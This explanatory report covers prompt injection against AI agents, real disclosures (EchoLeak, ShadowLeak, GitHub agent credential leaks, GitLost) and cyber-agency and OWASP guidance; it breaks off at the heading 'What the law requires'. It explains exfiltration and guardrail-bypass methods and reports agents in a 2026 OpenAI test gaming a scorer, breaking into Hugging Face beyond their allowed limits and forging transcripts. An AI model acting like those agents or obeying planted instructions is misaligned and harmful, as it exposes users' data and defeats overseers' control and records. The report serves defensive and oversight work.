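# Prompt injection defences and the oversight of AI agents: what companies buy, and how well it works

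## What is prompt injection, and why are AI agents open to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, such as an email, a web page, a CV or a comment in a code repository, and the model follows them against the intentions of the software's developer, its user, or both. If the software is a chatbot that only answers questions, the result is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. The stakes are higher with an AI agent, which is a language model that takes several steps towards a task using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may use the access its owner has given it to forward a confidential message or change a file.

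### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. It repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the end of the sequence. Chat products present this as a conversation between separate speakers, but the model receives a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how the software joins a list of messages, each labelled with a role, into one run of tokens, with special markers to show where each message starts and whose it is. "System" stands for the developer's standing directions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can use different markers, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. The markers are a convention that the model learns in training, and nothing in its machinery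 forces it to follow text behind one marker and ignore text behind another.

An agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. A tool is any function that the harness will run when the model requests it. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which again either answers or requests another call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these calls. Everything the model is given at a particular step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length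 of that context.

The model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the prompt for every later round, until the harness condenses the history to save space. A web page the agent fetched early on can still be in the context when the model decides whether to send an email.

Developers try to rank the sources of text by authority. In OpenAI's interface, a system message outranks a developer's, which outranks a user's, and a model is supposed to treat tool output as information and never as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how well models follow such labels. The researchers built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each token. They trained them on identical passages of web text wrapped in each role's markers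 in turn, so that the classifiers could learn only from the markers. When they applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, the style of the writing outweighed the markers. The passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

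The same measure predicted failures under attack. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This suggests that a command in a web page works on an agent partly because it sounds like something a user would write. The explanation is plausible for closed commercial models too, but it is an extrapolation, because the method needs access to a model's internals.

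### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Developers who built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made their prompts by adding a user's input to a sentence or two of their own. In September 2022 Riley Goodside gave a GPT-3 translation prompt some text that contained an instruction, and the model carried out the instruction instead of translating it. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Willison (2025) credits the phrase to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of a "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. The company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI ten days before that, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

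Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text enters through the box where the user types. Indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the model retrieves while it works, so the attacker needs no direct access to the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. When a user opened the assistant beside a web page, instructions on that page could steer it, even if they were invisible to human readers. An attacker could also plant text where a search was likely to find it, or email it to someone whose assistant handled the mail. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and listed assistants that read and send email among the likely targets. They showed that such attacks were possible at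 a time when few such assistants existed.

In jailbreaking, the user tries to get past the model's rules, typically to obtain something its maker trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text together. The confusion matters because developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give out forbidden information will conclude that only the model maker needs to worry about it.

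Sources still disagree about what the term covers. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software weaknesses many security teams use, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security points out. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection by a user. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's message imitates a more privileged role. Anyone buying "prompt injection protection" therefore needs to ask which of these attacks the product addresses. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, also criticises vendors' marketing for leaving this unclear.

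### One email in an inbox

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. Overnight, an outsider has sent a message that looks like a routine enquiry from a supplier but also contains instructions to the assistant. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a version in which the sender writes these instructions in white text, which a person will not see but the model processes like any other text. The assistant can read the instructions even if the manager never opens or notices the message.

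The harness sends the manager's request to the model, and the model calls the mail tool. The harness fetches the new messages and appends them to the prompt, so the supplier's enquiry is now in the context along with a calendar notice and a newsletter. If the injection works, the model next produces a tool call that the manager never wanted. In Anthropic's example, the call forwards messages containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The harness runs the call because it is well-formed, and the mail server accepts it because it comes from the manager's account. The model then returns to its task and writes the summary. Nobody has stolen a password or installed malicious software, and every component has worked as designed.

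The user may not notice a prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required the attacker to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains the injection. The assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents the rest as if nothing had happened. A log of the tool calls would reveal this, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complicated for most people to check. The competition favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider emailing a stranger's assistant would have to guess both.

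The wording of the manager's request matters too. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review all email and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. In OpenAI's example, a busy person asks an agent to respond to the overnight email, and the agent ends up sending that person's bank statements to the attacker. A request to "summarise" email is narrower than one to "deal with" it, so forwarding a message is further from what the user asked for. But a narrow request helps only to the extent that the model keeps to it, because a harness that gives the assistant a tool for sending mail leaves that tool available even when the user asks only for a summary.

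### What has to come together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asked what an agent must have before an attacker can use it to steal data, and named three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The manager's assistant has all of them through a single email account. If it had no access to private data, for example because its mailbox held only public announcements, an injected instruction could not make it leak anything worth stealing. If it handled only text that the manager wrote, the outsider would have no way to reach it. If it could read everything but send nothing, the confidential messages would stay where they are.

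It is hard to stop an agent from leaking data, because it can pass information to an outsider by sending an email, requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison observed that when researchers found such attacks in commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which the data had left. That works when the vendor controls the product's tools, but it does little for people who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files, another may fetch web pages and a third may post messages, and no single supplier is responsible for the combination.

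Willison's three conditions describe data theft, but an injection can do harm without stealing data. In the missed-deadline example, no data leaves the mailbox. The damage comes from an action the assistant had permission to take, so for agents in general the last condition should read "a way to send data out or to act". Even that doesn't cover every case. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing with planted text that gets an assistant to recommend the apartment regardless of what the user asked for. The assistant needs no private data and takes no action beyond answering. Removing one of the three conditions limits what an attacker can gain, which may be most of what matters to a company with confidential files, but it doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

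### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the text meant as data and add a new command, which the database then runs. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains. Programmers who use parameterised queries throughout can stop these attacks without having to recognise them.

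When Willison named prompt injection, he hoped for something similar, an interface that would accept instructions in one slot and data in another. One GPT-3 model already offered separate slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models had at the time.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models don't separate instructions from data. A database engine handles commands and stored values by different processes, he writes, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has only one process, which predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model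 to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or scan it for attacks, but he argues that these methods all try to add a distinction the model itself doesn't make. For example, when a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, hidden text in a candidate's CV can become an instruction to approve the candidate.

David C would rather compare a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects the risk to remain after every fix. A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI took a similar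 view of its own browser that month. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company considers some of these attacks likely to persist.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can be built with the separation between instructions and data that they now lack. Normally a token enters the model as the same list of numbers, called its embedding, whether it is part of an instruction or part of data. ASIDE keeps that embedding for tokens in instructions. For tokens in data, it splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by a quarter turn, so the model receives a different signal from its first layer onwards. The team then fine-tuned several small open models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. On one benchmark of instructions planted in text, the average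 attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it fell only from 45% to 36%.

These gains are evidence that the architecture can change, but they still fall far short of what a parameterised query provides. The rotation marks which text is data, but the model has to learn how to use that marking and sometimes gets it wrong. The tests also covered only single exchanges, not the long loops in which agents work.

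Better labels would still leave agents open to some attacks, because people want agents to act on what they read. An assistant that drafts replies to meeting requests has to let the contents of an email influence what it does next, and an attacker can exploit that influence without writing anything that looks like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the target with a plausible story. A false claim in an email is data, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop an assistant from believing the claim and sending the bank statements.

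## What has gone wrong in deployed agents?

Security researchers have found most of the known cases of prompt injection in working products. They show that an attack succeeds, tell the vendor, and publish once the vendor has had time to respond. Criminals and pranksters have also begun planting instructions for AI agents, but there is little evidence so far that they have gained much from it. The incident with the clearest victim was a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved no outside attacker.

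### Assistants that read email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. It worked if the employee who received the email later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message along with internal documents. The employee did not have to click on anything.

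The attack abused Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read. Copilot could not send email, so the planted instructions had it put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program sent those details out when it tried to load the image, which looked to the employee like a broken picture.

Microsoft had defences against each step. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from. The email got past the classifier because it read like a request to a human colleague. The link took a form that the filter did not recognise, and the image request went through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Each defence covered only the versions of the attack that its designers had foreseen.

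Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind because the product it targeted was real. The attack itself was a demonstration, and Microsoft said it knew of no use against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 (critical) on a standard ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

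The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a closely related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material for long reports. This attack also began with an email containing text hidden from human readers. Users who had connected Deep Research to Gmail had given it permission to read their inbox and visit web pages. With those two permissions, the agent could find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's address. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This was also a demonstration, with no evidence of a campaign against the public.

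### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On a public project, outsiders can open an issue, for example to report a bug, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Some projects use an AI agent to respond to these automatically. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs, and those jobs may have access to the keys and access tokens that the project uses for other services.

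On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that outsiders could hijack three such agents and make them leak those credentials. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In his post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces in part, Guan traces all three cases to one design. The same job holds the project's secrets, lets the agent run tools, and has it read titles, issues and comments that strangers wrote.

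Anthropic's agent followed an instruction in a pull request's title to run a command, then posted the output as a comment. Google's agent published its own API key, which gives access to a paid service. The Copilot Agent was harder to exploit because GitHub had added three protections around the model: a filter on the environment where the agent's programs run, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past those as well, according to a press report that ThreatCluster also carries. A firewall is a weak defence against this kind of theft. The stolen secrets can reach the attacker through a comment or a saved change on GitHub itself, which the agent must be able to access to do its job, according to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.

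These were also demonstrations, and the vendors responded modestly. Google paid a bounty of $1,337 and credited Guan and four colleagues. According to the news site Daily AI Bites, Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool was not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. The weakness remains, and projects that follow the warning can't use the tool to check code from strangers, which many would want an automatic reviewer to do.

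Another GitHub case shows the danger of giving an agent more access than its task needs. In July 2026 the firm Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets projects hand routine work to an AI agent. Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, describes how an attacker with no account in an organisation could file an issue on one of its public projects and get the agent to reveal private code. The vulnerable workflow had standing permission to read every project in the organisation, including the private ones. GitHub's guardrails made the agent refuse at first, but it complied when a single word was added to the issue's text. If the workflow had been able to read only the project where the issue was filed, the attacker could not have obtained the private code through it, whatever the issue said.

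Reports of similar flaws in other coding tools appeared within weeks. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other platform for software teams, could make an agent use a developer's access against that developer. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro could leak data after a user opened a malicious workspace and sent the agent a message.

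### Agents that browse the web

In July 2026 Willison wrote about a demonstration attack on Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Both the method and the fix are public. Claude fetched a web page whose server showed planted instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the same address would have seen nothing odd. The attack abused a modest permission that let Claude's fetching tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to whoever ran the site by choosing which links to follow.

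Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links. It paid the researchers no bounty, saying its own staff had already found the problem. The fix closes this route whatever text a page contains, which training cannot guarantee, but it also makes the tool less capable, since much of browsing is following links.

Attackers can also hijack an agent without prompt injection. That same month the firm Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension offers nine ready-made tasks, which start when the user clicks, and that it did not check whether a click was genuine. Any other extension in the browser could forge a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed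 Claude to act without asking. An attacker did not need to plant any text, so a filter for injected instructions would not have detected the attack.

### What real attackers have tried

Researchers choose their own targets, so their demonstrations show what is possible but very little about how often it happens. In April 2026 Google published a study of how other people were using prompt injection on the web. Its analysts searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people checked the results.

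Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had planted jokes that changed an assistant's tone. Others wanted to add useful context to AI summaries, promote their business over its rivals, or keep AI agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several carried commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought these unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

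Other writers tend to repeat Google's figure of a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its post also does not mention adjusting for the size of the monthly archives, which can differ by as much as half. The scan missed most social media and any injection with unfamiliar wording. These gaps make it weak evidence of how fast malicious injection is growing, though it is fair evidence that people are attempting it.

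Later reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The same month, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools, sold in closed criminal forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. The calendar invitations require the least action from the victim, because an invitation can appear in a calendar before anyone has accepted it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it.

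Proofpoint sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its account is restrained. It calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF samples, because of where the seller had put it in the file. It had not seen the hidden-text technique used regularly or on a large scale. It attributes this to criminals having little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. The trade press covered the findings in August. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), an article updated in November, still reports that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation.

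### Why successful attacks are hard to count

Google and Zscaler counted web pages that try to hijack agents, but not how often those pages succeeded. A page that tells agents to send money may have fooled hundreds of them or none, and you can't tell which from the page. To count successes, someone would have to search the records of the companies whose agents were fooled. In those records, a hijacked agent can look like one doing its job, as the manager's email assistant did in the earlier example.

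In the EchoLeak demonstration, the data left through one of Microsoft's own services. In the GitHub cases, it left as a comment or a code change, which those agents routinely produce. ShadowLeak was worse for customers because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that the theft could therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks through EchoLeak is some evidence that there were none, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records. The same statement from a customer about its own agents may be weaker evidence, because the customer may have no such records to search.

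The shortage of known victims could therefore mean that few attacks succeed or that many succeed unnoticed. The crude bait that Google found and the unfinished state of the criminal tools make the first explanation more likely, at least up to the middle of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about careful attacks on a single company, because the attacker would plant nothing on the public web and would have no reason to buy a tool from a forum.

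### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were in internal testing, not in use by customers. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability in which each agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents apart from one another and off the open internet.

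METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They trace the trouble to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the required way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and while doing so found that the store from which they downloaded software packages also let them leave messages for other agents.

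About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, although OpenAI had never built such a check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked so that they could defeat the check.

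According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, obtained some of the company's internal credentials and data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

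Nobody had injected an instruction. The task prompts told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and took part anyway. The agents received requests and assignments from one another, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. A filter might have flagged some of those messages. But the cheating began before the board existed, and no outsider had sent the kind of commands that injection filters are built to find. The incident is a reason to watch what agents do and to be able to stop them, and companies that cite it as a reason to buy injection filters have misread it.

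OpenAI had monitoring, and it partly worked. On 27 June, in an earlier run of the same benchmark, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Just over a week later, the store went down under the load, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents found a new route the next day.

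Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Another alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day it linked its agents to the intrusion. It then halted the benchmark, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and at first cut off all outbound network access from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped all use of the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That may be right, but the failure in June was an error of judgement after a person had seen the alert.

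The records were not entirely reliable either. METR found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contained such substitutions. All the ones it found were small tests. It could have missed subtler ones, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. Copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

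## Why do buyers, regulators and insurers now ask for these controls?

Most of the pressure on companies to protect their AI agents comes as advice. Since late 2025, cyber agencies in five countries, the US standards body NIST and the non-profit OWASP have published guidance advising companies to limit what their agents can do and to monitor them. None of this guidance binds a private company by itself, but a customer can make any of it a condition of a contract. The European Union has binding law, but it applies mainly to companies that develop models and to certain high-risk uses.

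### How widely companies use agents

Writers on agent security agree that the use of agents is growing, but they rarely give a number. Six national cyber agencies write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they don't say how many or where. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) also reports that companies and government bodies are using more agents.

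When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) announced its list of risks for agents, it quoted three people who work for companies that sell security products. Their impressions of how companies use agents differed. Steve Wilson, co-chair of the project's board, said agents had moved that year from experiments to real deployments. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security described agents in production as still in their early stages. Keren Katz of Tenable, who helped lead the work on the list, said companies often don't realise that agents are running on their systems. If she is right, a survey that asks companies about their agents will miss some.

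The evidence about why buyers hesitate is somewhat better. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public how to make agents secure (CAISI, 2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are a barrier to adoption. The commenters chose to respond, so they are not a representative sample of companies, and CAISI's request had already suggested that security risks could curb adoption. But if they are right, vendors have a commercial reason to add controls before any of their customers suffers an attack.

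### What the cyber agencies advise

The Australian agency wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They published it on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case:

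- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets the system up. A customer support agent might check its permissions only when it starts, and go on acting on them after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
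- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner didn't intend. An insider asks an agent that installs software updates to delete the firewall's logs as well, and it does so because its permissions allow it.
- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, so that one agent's error or a malicious tool affects the rest.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards which agent, or which design choice, caused a wrong payment.

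Prompt injection causes problems in more than one of these categories, but much of the list has nothing to do with it. For example, the insider who wants the logs deleted can ask the agent directly. A filter for injected instructions therefore addresses only part of what worries the agencies. They recommend such filters as one of several input controls that can "partially mitigate" common risks.

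The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices but, apart from stressing least privilege, gives buyers little help in deciding which to adopt first. The agencies support their categories with scenarios but offer no incident counts or trials to show which practices reduce harm. They acknowledge that tools and standards for securing agents are immature. Their recommendations are still reasonable because many, such as short-lived passwords and separate accounts, are long-established security practices. However, the evidence for the recommendations comes mostly from other kinds of software.

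The agencies' strictest advice, and the easiest to overlook, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out the manager's email assistant, because an ordinary work inbox is full of sensitive material. A company that deploys one anyway has chosen to exceed that advice, and much of its spending on controls then goes towards managing the resulting risk.

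All of this is guidance, presented as general material and not legal advice, with no liability accepted for its use. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to read it and mentioned live monitoring, logs and a way to stop an agent as measures they might adopt. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises clients to expect more compliance demands and to build "defensible records" of how they have reduced the risk. Law firms sell that kind of help, but the advice makes sense because a company that ignored well-publicised recommendations would find it harder to argue after an incident that it had been careful.

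### What the OWASP rankings measure

OWASP publishes one list of risks for software built on language models and another for agents. Security vendors often cite the first list because prompt injection is at the top, where it remains in the third version, published on 4 August 2026. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

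The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how OWASP ranked the risks. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It combined these data with a vote among practitioners, which received three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns.

OWASP attributes the gap to defensive work: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working. That may be part of the explanation, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if few attackers had tried or if most successful attacks never reached a database. Vulnerability databases list reported flaws, usually in products, and a company whose own agent is hijacked may have no product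 flaw to report.

By contrast, practitioners voted misinformation (wrong or unsupported output that a person or another program then acts on) near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. A company that based its budget on recorded incidents would spend more on catching its agents' ordinary mistakes and less on stopping attackers.

The two kinds of evidence agree best on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. OWASP uses this term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. It recommends removing tools and narrowing the permissions of the rest, which may not require a new product. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the other entries, which range from tampered training data to attacks that run up a company's computing bill.

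OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, covers models that can use tools, keep a memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems. More than 100 people contributed, and the expert board that reviewed it included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP highlighted the risks of hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. The list is a useful checklist for design reviews, but it is not a regulation, despite its official reviewers.

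OWASP also has commercial ties. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced four new sponsors, including the security vendors F5 and WitnessAI, and an expanded directory of security products. It also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs. Sponsors benefit when buyers take the risks seriously. But the project's central advice is that developers should assume an injection will eventually succeed and restrict what the model can do and where its output can go, which does not promote filters. David C of the UK's cyber security centre recommended much the same in 2025.

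### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several documents on agents in 2026, all of them voluntary or still in draft. In February it launched an initiative to develop standards for agents' security, how they prove their identity and how they work with one another. The law firm Pillsbury thinks this work may come to influence procurement rules, vendor checks and perhaps what supervisors expect in regulated industries, noting that many organisations already build their AI governance around an earlier voluntary NIST framework. This would be a familiar route, in which customers copy a voluntary standard into their contracts and suppliers then have to comply.

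Anyone looking for these documents needs to know that the US government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is an AI agent in the ordinary sense. CAISI also seems to have changed its name, since the October guidance comes from a NIST "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

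NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and says they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. It recommends least privilege, network access only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and a way to stop an agent quickly. It advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models, and notes that it is voluntary.

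The agencies' guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and that break the limits set on them. The agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat injection as the main cause of a control incident. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition, but the theft of confidential email through a hijacked assistant would count only as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, however serious the loss. The distinction is sensible for people who study why agents exceed their instructions, but a company that copied the definition into its incident plan would leave out the attack it is most likely to have bought protection against.

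NIST is also revising its vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. A draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) appeared on 9 November. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the defences against them, and is taking comments until 18 December. Shared definitions would help buyers, because vendors currently mean different things by "prompt injection". Until NIST finishes the document, a contract that refers to it should give the draft's date.

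### What the law requires

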